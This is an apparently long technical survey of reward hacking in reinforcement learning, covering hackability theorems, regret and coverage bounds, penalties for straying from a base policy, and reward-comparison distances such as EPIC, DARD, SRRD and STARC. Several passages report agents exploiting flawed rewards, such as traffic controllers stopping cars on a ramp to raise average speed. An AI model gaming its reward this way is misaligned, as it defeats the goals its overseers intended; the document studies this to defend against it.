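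The result also depends on how many behaviours the agent tries. Suppose it tries them at random and keeps the one with the highest learned return. After 10 tries it averages 9.4 true points, and after 100 tries almost exactly 10. After a million tries it has a 63 percent chance of having found the exception, and its average drops to 3.7. After ten million, the average is close to zero.

Some learning methods are slow to find rare behaviour. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient methods, which make an output more likely when its reward is above average. They prove that if two rewards differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on either one gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. This is because an output influences each update in proportion to its current probability, so the probability of a rare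 output rises slowly.

That objection to the example is valid, but it is only partly reassuring for Atari. The proof covers a single choice with exact gradients, and the probability it requires shrinks exponentially with training time. Atari games also involve many choices. A random player who makes 20 two-way choices produces any particular sequence only about once in a million games, but an agent can learn the sequence one step at a time if each step raises the learned reward a little.

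El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure as the true goal plus an independent error, and study how well the measure correlates with the goal among the options that score highest on it. If the errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the correlation can become negative, and stricter selection then does harm. They suggest that with such errors, selecting a smaller share than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation across all options. At $\rho = 0.99$ the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires $\rho = 0.99995$.

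Errors can also depend on the goal, as in the example, where the only behaviour measured wrongly is a worthless one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and maximising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. A scatterplot of a few hundred Atari games contains almost no information about how common very large errors are or where they occur.

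### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising an imperfect reward is certain to be safe. They call any reward that stands in for the true one a "proxy", whether it is learned or written by hand. A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if one policy in the set has a higher expected proxy return than another but a lower expected true return. Otherwise it is unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

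A learned reward can rank one set of policies perfectly and still misrank a policy outside that set. Suppose three policies have true returns of 0, 4 and 10 and learned returns of 0, 6 and 10, so the rank correlation is perfect. A fourth policy plays like the first or the third with equal probability, so both its returns average 5. It ranks above the second policy under the true reward, by 5 to 4, but below it under the learned reward, by 5 to 6.

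Their main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust the action probabilities of some policy slightly in any direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step, but it makes no assumption about how the game works.

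The proof writes a policy's expected return as the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Both returns are therefore linear functions of the same visit counts. Unless the two functions rise in the same direction, some small change in the counts raises one and lowers the other, and an open set of policies contains a policy that makes that change.

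The problem remains even among nearly optimal policies, since they too contain an open set. But for any finite list of policies with at least two different patterns of visits, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor rates them all the same. They gradually change the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of some pair. The pair must tie at that point, and a tie does not reverse the true preference, so the changed reward is still unhackable.

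An Atari game has finitely many states because the console's memory is finite. But a neural network has far fewer weights than the game has states, so it can't adjust its action probabilities independently in each one. The open-set condition therefore probably fails for the policies a network can represent, and if it does, the theorem doesn't prove that every imperfect Atari reward is hackable. Some individual rewards clearly are hackable, though, since a reward only has to rank one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true score. The Bayesian REX reward for Beam Rider ranked an idle policy above four that scored points.

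A reward can be hackable without ever being hacked, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition counts a misranked pair of policies even if no training run would ever move from one to the other. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular agent will fail.

### Low training error and high regret

Other results bound how much harm an error in the learned reward can do. They often express this harm as regret, the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward.

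Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound for language models that applies equally well to the example. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true return of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected learned return. Then

$$\left|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \le C(\pi)\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}.$$

The error here is the reward model's average error on the kind of data it trained on. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures how far the policy departs from that data. It is the root mean square, taken over the data, of each behaviour's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the data. The coefficient is infinite if the policy ever does something that has zero probability in the data.

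The proof starts from the fact that the policy's average error equals an average over the original data in which each error is multiplied by its ratio. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the root mean square of the errors times the root mean square of the ratios.

In the example, the root mean squared error is 0.02. A policy that chooses only the ordinary 10-point behaviours, which make up one eleventh of the data, has a coefficient of $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.3, so its learned return can be wrong by at most 0.07. A policy that always chooses the exception has a coefficient of 1,000, so its learned return can be wrong by up to 20. Its actual error is exactly 20, so no tighter general bound of this form is possible. The regret is 10 points, the largest possible, even though the training error is tiny.

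The regret bound for EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues introduced, also depends on which behaviour the comparison covers.

### Proxies that correlate under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using correlation. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. A reward is an $r$-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

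Write $J_b$ and $\hat J_b$ for the base policy's true and proxy returns, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards over the steps it visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J_b}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J_b}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. It equals the squared coverage coefficient, minus 1, with the base policy's visits as the data. The bound holds only if every action the new policy takes in a state is one the base policy sometimes takes in that state.

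One way to derive the bound is to split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder gets larger as $r$ gets smaller. An agent can raise its proxy return through either part, but the gain from the remainder can't exceed the square-root term, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

In the example, each behaviour is a one-step game and the base policy chooses at random, which earns 5 points on average. Always choosing the exception raises the proxy return by 15 points, or 4.74 standard deviations. The square-root term is $\sqrt{0.00004 \times 1{,}000{,}000}$, or 6.32. The bound therefore guarantees that the true return falls by at most 1.58 standard deviations, or 5 points, and the actual loss is 5 points. The bound guarantees a true return of at least 9.94 for the policy that chooses ordinary 10-point behaviours.

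Published Atari comparisons don't meet the conditions for this guarantee. The theorem uses correlation over single steps, with later steps discounted, while the scatterplots compare totals over windows or whole games. The two correlations can differ sharply, for example when the learned reward arrives a few steps late.

Choosing suitable recordings is easier than meeting the other condition, that the new agent stay close to the recorded play. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the play of one fixed policy, which could serve as the base, as could a mixture of saved agents. But nothing keeps an agent close to the recorded play if it starts from scratch and maximises only the learned reward. Random actions in the recordings would keep the divergence finite, but it could still be enormous after a few dozen choices. An experimenter can easily calculate the step-by-step correlation from the emulator's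 log, but a high correlation guarantees little unless something also limits how far the agent departs from the recordings.

### More capable agents and sudden shifts

Pan and colleagues tested what happens to true reward as agents get better at optimising a flawed one. Besides River Raid, they used simulations of traffic, pandemic rules and insulin dosing, and wrote nine flawed rewards by hand. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of a road. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

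Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases the true reward fell. In four of those five, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

The clearest sudden shift was in traffic control, where the true goal was a short average commute but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then went faster, but the few on the ramp never arrived. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out political cost, and larger networks learned to impose restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. Both changes were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

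Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In River Raid, the team trained an agent on a proxy that rewarded survival but gave too little weight to smooth movement. Both rewards rose at first, but the true reward fell with longer training. The paper's summary still lists this proxy as harmless, probably because the summary reflects the experiments on network size.

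To check whether the proxies were simply bad, Pan and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between proxy and true returns over 30 recorded episodes. They compared two saved versions of an agent, one from the first 1 percent of training and one from the point where it earned the most proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the later version but usually still high. It was negative in only one of their four environments, the traffic merge with speed as the proxy.

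Each of these coefficients describes one policy's episodes, so it can't capture a change between policies. If an agent moves to a strategy with a higher proxy return and a lower true return, the episodes with higher proxy returns under that strategy may still have higher true returns. Correlation did give some warning of reward hacking, since the most highly correlated pairs showed none and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. This is at best suggestive evidence about learned rewards, because it comes from nine handwritten proxies.

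The team also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often each detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, when guessing would score 50 percent.

### Why overrating costs more than underrating

Suppose the rare error in the example is reversed, so that one behaviour in a million has a true return of 10 and a learned return of −10. The correlation is again 0.99998. This time the agent loses nothing, because it chooses one of the many other behaviours worth 10 points.

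Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ for the best under the learned one. Since $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a learned return as $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \left[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\right].$$

The first bracket is how much the learned reward underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. Underrating any other policy does not affect this limit, but overrating any policy can do harm because it can lead the agent to choose that policy as $\hat\pi$.

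Overrating can mislead the agent in many more cases than underrating, which matters only when it affects the best policy. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, one of which is best, and the model has a 1 percent chance of seriously misjudging any given policy. If the errors are all underratings, there is a 1 percent chance that one affects the best policy and the agent chooses the second best instead. If they are all overratings large enough to put a policy on top, the agent is almost certain to choose one of the other 999.

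Underrating can still cause large regret when no other behaviour is worth nearly as much as the best one. If the one-in-a-million behaviour were worth 20 points and the model gave it 0, the agent would choose a 10-point behaviour and the regret would be 10, as in the original example. But the agent would still match the best ordinary play in the recordings, whereas overrating left it with the worst.

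Shang and colleagues find the same asymmetry during training. Underrating an output usually does no harm if its learned reward is below the policy's starting average, unless the output is one of the best. Underrating a mediocre output can even help, by keeping the agent from settling on it. In one of their simulations, the best output earned 1, a mediocre but more probable output earned 0.8, and the rest earned −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there. When the researchers cut that output's reward to −1, the policy went directly to the best one. A labeller who marks down punching monkeys in Kangaroo might help an agent in the same way.

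They then adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes in which the worse outputs all had below-average learned rewards. They trained four language models on each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory of which errors are dangerous has not yet produced a reliable test.

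### Staying close to the recorded behaviour

The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for leaving the base policy's territory and maximise

$$\hat J(\pi) - \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

In the example, the multiplier $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.02. The exception has a learned return of 20 and a penalty of $0.02 \times 1{,}000$, which leaves 0. The ordinary 10-point behaviours have 9.94 left after the penalty, so they now score higher than the exception. The best policy under this objective still chooses the exception about 0.2 percent of the time, but its true return averages 9.98.

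Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on tasks like those of Pan and colleagues. For insulin dosing, the true reward was patient health. They estimated the divergence with a network trained to distinguish the two policies' visits. The table gives median true returns over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
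| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks, but it has to cover the states the agent reaches as well as its actions. In insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses add up to very different glucose levels, and a penalty on actions alone scored −74.8, worse than the base policy. The results are somewhat optimistic because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true return. Someone without the true reward could not choose the strength that way or calculate $r$.

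The penalty also keeps the agent from straying far from the reference policy when straying would help. If the example also contained a one-in-a-million behaviour that truly earned 20 points, the penalty would reduce its value to 0 as well. A Breakout agent held close to recordings without tunnelling might never learn to tunnel. In the pandemic task, the penalised agent improved on the base policy by only about a tenth as much as an agent trained on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a weak reference policy makes this trade-off unworkable, because a strong penalty holds the agent near poor behaviour and a weak one lets it exploit the learned reward.

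*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In five environments, these agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the penalty above. But the correlation doesn't limit the true reward in states the base policy never visits. The true reward could be arbitrarily bad there, so no guarantee based on the correlation can cover those states.

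### Sampling again as the policy moves

The alternative is to let the agent's behaviour change and collect new data as it does. In the example, if half the recordings came from the trained agent, the correlation would fall from 0.99998 to −0.52. An Atari experimenter can check this without new labels by adding the new agent's games to the scatterplot and recalculating the coefficient. Correcting the reward requires new labels unless the experimenter can make better use of the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to existing comparisons of behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce. This saves labelling, but it cannot supply information about behaviour that nobody has compared.

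Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair a reward with new comparisons each round. They prove that if the best policy for the repaired reward stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then the labeller has compared the two policies' behaviour, and a reward consistent with those comparisons can't rank a truly worse policy above the reference.

The theorem requires a labeller who never makes a mistake, judges each trajectory by how far it falls short of optimal play, and compares every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of the other. The repaired reward must then agree with every answer. In Atari, labels cover less than 1 percent of play, and human labels contain mistakes. Each round also requires more training, and the policy may never stop changing. If it does stop, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will match the reference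 policy, which may itself play badly.

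## Comparing reward functions directly, transition by transition

A learned reward can correlate highly with the true reward even if it trains bad policies. Two rewards can also correlate poorly at every step, or even negatively, and still lead to the same policies, so an experimenter who trusted the correlation would reject a good learned reward. Several research groups have designed distances between reward functions that are intended to ignore such harmless differences. These distances compare rewards on single transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and don't require a trained agent.

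### Potential shaping

Suppose a player walks in a loop through three screens, A, B and C, and picks up a treasure worth 10 points when moving from C back to A. The player can also stand still, which earns nothing.

| Move | True score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 20 |
| B to C | 0 | 20 |
| C to A | 10 | −30 |

Over these moves, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is −1, but a full circuit earns 10 under both, so after 50 circuits both totals are 500. If the game stops partway round a circuit, the learned total is 20 or 40 higher than the true total, no matter how long the game has lasted.

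The learned reward here is the score plus the change in a potential $\Phi$, a number attached to each state. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 20 and 40. With a discount factor $\gamma$, potential shaping turns a reward $R$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. Over $T$ steps, the shaping adds $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the discounted return. The first term fades as $T$ grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started, so the best policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that any other kind of addition changes the best policies for some reward and some environment.

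The shaping terms cancel exactly only when the return uses the same discount as the shaping. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaping in the treasure game would lower the undiscounted sum over 50 circuits from 500 to 470.

If potential shaping adds reward for a move, it must subtract that reward when the agent moves back. The climbing reward that GPT-4o wrote for Kangaroo is not potential shaping, because it subtracts nothing when the agent moves down. A learned reward that arrives ten steps after each point is undiscounted shaping, provided the state records how much reward is still to come.

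Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies whatever the rules of the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates two standards of equivalence, having the same best policies and ranking all policies in the same order. The second is stricter, because rewards with the same best policies may rank the others differently.

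Shaping is especially likely to change preferences between short clips because the clips start in different states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, over an infinite horizon, shaping is guaranteed to preserve preferences between sets of trajectories only if the sets have the same distribution of starting states. In the treasure game, a clip from A through B to C earns no points but has a learned return of 40, while a clip from B through C to A earns 10 points but has a learned return of −10. Synthetic labels would favor the second clip, so training on them would remove the shaping. Labels from a person who likes to see the player approach the treasure might restore some of it.

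### How EPIC removes shaping

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced, first converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma L(s') - L(s) - \gamma \bar L.$$

Here $L(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$, taken over random actions and next states, and $\bar L$ is the average of $L$ over random states. The method draws all these states and actions independently. If shaping raises the potential of $s'$, it raises the reward for arriving there but lowers $L(s')$, the average reward for leaving, and the two changes cancel. The same happens in reverse for $s$. The last term is the same for every transition and removes any constant shift.

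In the treasure game, take $\gamma = 1$ and make the three screens equally likely. The averages cover jumps to all three screens, including jumps the game doesn't allow, such as A straight to C. For the score, the average reward for leaving A, B and C is 0, 0 and 3.33, and the overall average is 1.11. For the learned reward, which would give 40 for jumping from A to C and −20 for going backwards from B to A or from C to B, the averages are 20, 0 and −16.67, and the overall average is again 1.11. The canonical reward for picking up the treasure is

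$$10 + 0 - 3.33 - 1.11 = 5.56$$

under the score and

$$-30 + 20 + 16.67 - 1.11 = 5.56$$

under the learned reward. The other two moves also match, at −1.11 for A to B and 2.22 for B to C.

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution that the experimenter chooses. It converts $\rho$ to the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, as episode return correlation does. In the treasure game, canonicalizing the rewards raises $\rho$ from −1 to 1, so the distance falls from 1 to 0.

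### The regret bound

As before, $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ are the best policies under the true reward $R$ and the learned reward $\hat R$, and $J$ is the true return, here discounted. For games with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

Here $\|R\|_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. The constant $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies' behavior. It must be large enough that $K$ times any transition's probability in the coverage distribution is at least that transition's probability under either policy, at every time step. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no value of $K$ is large enough and the bound gives no guarantee. Giving every transition equal probability avoids this, but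 $K$ can then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 18 million for 1,000 states and 18 joystick actions.

The bound is loose even in the best case, when $K$ is 1. Suppose one step in 100 earns a point and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the root-mean-square reward is 0.1 and typical play has a discounted return of about 1. An EPIC distance of 0.01, equivalent to a correlation of 0.9998, still allows a regret of 1.6. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

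Calculating EPIC doesn't use the rules of the environment, so the same distance also gives a bound for a changed environment, with a different $K$. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards on a nine-square grid. Both have the same best policy if the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent can slip, the best policy for one reward takes a penalty of 1 to stay away from a square with a penalty of 4. Training agents on the grid without slipping would not reveal this difference.

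### EPIC against two simpler distances

The experiments compare EPIC with episode return correlation (ERC) and the nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC). NPEC searches for the rescaled and shaped version of one reward that is closest to the other. In PointMass, where the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle, the EPIC distance between equivalent hand-written rewards was below 0.001. The NPEC distance for one equivalent pair was 0.58, an error about as large as ERC's in the same task, because the search stopped before finding the best match. The NPEC calculations took 31 hours. Each of the other methods took less than two hours, and a rougher version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

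In the PointMaze task, Gleave and colleagues measured each reward's distance from the true one on random play, expert play and a mixture of the two. The last column gives the true returns of new agents trained with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC: random | EPIC: expert | EPIC: mixture | NPEC: random | NPEC: expert | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.039 | −6.30 |
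| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.009 | 1.333 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, position only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.817 | 2.706 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, position and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 1.067 | 2.040 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | 0.0007 | 0.006 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards the same way on all three kinds of play. NPEC's results depended much more on which recordings were used. On random play, it placed the position-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true game score as the preference reward, but on expert play only twice as far. Several of the NPEC values also contain large approximation errors, because they exceed 1, the maximum for an exact NPEC distance.

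On the mixture, EPIC distances measured in the original maze separated the two rewards that worked after the wall moved from the three that failed. On random and expert play, they didn't separate the groups, because Mirage, the reward designed to defeat such tests, was closer to the true reward than either of the rewards that worked. The evidence is weaker within each group. The preference reward was farther from the true reward than the reward learned from true values was, yet its agents did better. Five rewards in two clear groups can't establish how well EPIC ranks rewards of similar quality, although Gleave and colleagues also found that distance and regret fell together as each reward model trained.

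On the mixture, EPIC showed the problem with Mirage much more clearly than episode returns did. The correlation between canonical rewards was 0.68, compared with 0.94 between returns.

### Rewards for transitions that cannot happen

The canonical form averages over pairs of states drawn independently, so most of the pairs may be impossible transitions. A hand-written formula has a definite value for them, but a neural network has never been trained on them and can output almost anything.

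The treasure game shows how much this can distort the EPIC distance. Suppose a network outputs the learned reward from the table on every allowed move and 0 for standing still, but also outputs 0 for the three impossible jumps, which were not in its training data. An agent in the game would receive the same rewards from this network as from the shaped reward. But the average reward for leaving A is now 6.67 instead of 20, and the other averages change too. The canonical rewards for the three moves become 18.89, 2.22 and −14.44, which have a correlation of −1 with the score's canonical rewards. EPIC therefore gives the network's reward the maximum distance of 1 from the score, even though both have the same best policies.

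Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, raise this objection with the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It replaces the canonical form with

$$C_T(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma L_T(s') - L_T(s) - \gamma B(s,s').$$

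$L_T(s)$ is again an average reward for leaving $s$, but the average covers only next states that the model predicts can follow $s$. $B(s,s')$ is the average reward for going from a state that can follow $s$ to one that can follow $s'$. $B$ may still include pairs in which the second state can't follow the first, but the two are at least close together.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on random play. The "noisy" reward is a shaped version of the true reward that returns random numbers for impossible transitions.

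| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noisy | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from shaped true rewards | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noisy | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Learned from shaped true rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

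EPIC placed all three Bouncing Balls rewards far from the true one, although agents trained on them outscored an agent trained on the true reward, which scored 9.6. When the researchers trained a network on the kind of random state pairs that EPIC uses, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014, which supports their explanation. For this task, they had deliberately chosen network inputs that would cause errors on impossible transitions, so the size of the effect may not be typical. They made no such choice in Reacher, but EPIC still ranked the preference reward above the one that trained a far better agent. DARD ranked the two correctly, but the gap between its distances, 0.050 and 0.064, is too small to suggest so large a drop in return.

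DARD's comparison also holds only if the environment's rules stay the same, whereas EPIC's does not depend on the environment. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as in PointMaze. Subtracting the rewards of nearby transitions then leaves mostly noise.

### Recordings with few of the possible transitions

Even possible transitions may be missing from the recordings. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has 10,000 pairs of squares but fewer than 400 possible transitions for an agent that moves one square at a time. EPIC's averages have gaps if the researcher has only recorded rewards and no reward function to query. In an eight-state example, the canonical reward for one transition should have been the same in every trial,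 despite random shaping. Over 1,000 trials, its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 percent missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) builds its averages from states that follow one another in the recordings:

$$\begin{aligned}C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma M(s',S_1) - M(s,S_2) - \gamma M(S_3,S_4)\\ &+ \gamma^2 M(S_1,S_5) - \gamma M(S_2,S_6)\\ &+ \gamma M(S_3,S_6) - \gamma^2 M(S_4,S_5).\end{aligned}$$

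$M(X,Y)$ is the average reward for going from the states in $X$ to the states in $Y$. $S_1$ contains the states that follow $s'$, and $S_2$ those that follow $s$. $S_3$ contains the starting states of all recorded transitions, and $S_4$ the states that follow them. $S_5$ contains the states that follow $S_1$, and $S_6$ those that follow $S_2$. The first line resembles EPIC but does not remove all the shaping, and the other two lines cancel what remains. Only the last line pairs states where one may not follow the other, and the recordings should contain at least some of those pairs.

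In simulations on 20-by-20 grids, the researchers compared samples from a reward function and a shaped copy of it. A perfect method would give a distance of zero between the two. SRRD came closer to zero than DARD or EPIC when coverage was low. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did almost as badly as comparing the raw rewards.

SRRD's error can be large even when it is smaller than that of EPIC and DARD. In another grid experiment, two shaped copies of one reward had an SRRD distance of about 0.58 even when the sample contained every possible transition. That distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.33, although the two rewards are equivalent. EPIC and DARD did worse, with distances of 0.63 to 0.70. When the researchers added random noise up to five times the size of the largest reward, all three methods did about as badly as using no canonical form.

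### STARC and the ordering of policies

Once the rules of the environment are fixed, redistributing reward among an action's possible next states is as harmless as potential shaping and rescaling, provided the expected reward stays the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 2 for the first and 0 for the second has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for each, so swapping one scheme for the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on a proof that two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by such redistribution, potential shaping and positive rescaling. EPIC and DARD don't remove redistribution, so they can give a nonzero distance between rewards that order all policies the same way.

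STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove all three. One version replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{S'}$ is an average over the states $S'$ that can follow $s$ after action $a$, weighted by their probability. $V(s)$ is the discounted return an agent can expect from $s$ under some fixed policy, such as random play. Shaping by $\Phi$ lowers $V(s)$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so it drops out. The method then divides each result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two are.

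Skalse and colleagues also criticise EPIC's bound for measuring regret against the size of the rewards instead of as a share of what the agent could have gained. If the best and worst policies differ by 1 point, losing that point is a total failure, even if individual rewards run into the thousands. They prove that every STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst regret, measured as a share of the possible gain. A small distance guarantees low regret, and a large one guarantees that the learned reward ranks some policy above a much better one. Any two distances that give both limits differ by at most a constant factor.

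The lower limit exists only because STARC uses the rules of the environment. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower limit that holds in every environment. In an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so no reward can cause regret.

To compare the methods, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. Changing how STARC measured size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873. The improvement is modest. An exact calculation is possible only in environments this small.

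In Reacher, the distance had to be estimated from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but a researcher who saw only the 0.90 could easily have rejected a reward equivalent to the true one.

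### Obstacles on Atari

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these distances as particularly suitable for offline evaluation when a dataset includes the true rewards. Recordings of Atari games include those rewards, but the states are harder to deal with.

EPIC needs the reward for jumping from any recorded state to any other. A reward network can compute this for any pair of screens, but the emulator awards points only for steps it simulates, so a jump from the first level to the fifth has no true reward.

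An experimenter can avoid this by treating both rewards as functions of the newest state alone. But Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that EPIC then reduces to the plain Pearson correlation. If the average reward is $m$, the canonical form is

$$R(s') + \gamma m - m - \gamma m = R(s') - m,$$

and subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation.

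This is a real loss in Atari, because each state is a stack of the last few screens. A network given only the newest stack can compare its screens and output the change in some potential from one screen to the next. During play, this is ordinary shaping. EPIC would not remove it, because the formula treats the reward as a function of one state. In the treasure game, a network that took the last two screens as input could output 20, 20 and −30, and its EPIC distance from the score would be 1.

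For rewards of this kind, DARD subtracts the average reward over the states that could have come next. The result measures how much better the actual next screen was than its alternatives. In most Atari games one joystick movement changes the screen very little, so DARD would probably run into the problem it had in PointMaze. Wulfe and colleagues left tasks with images to future work, partly because those tasks would need a learned transition model. Atari doesn't need one, because researchers can save the emulator's state, try an action and then restore the saved state.

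Sparse scoring makes every version of this comparison less reliable. If a game awards points on one step in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 transitions contains about ten scoring steps, and the correlation depends on those ten.

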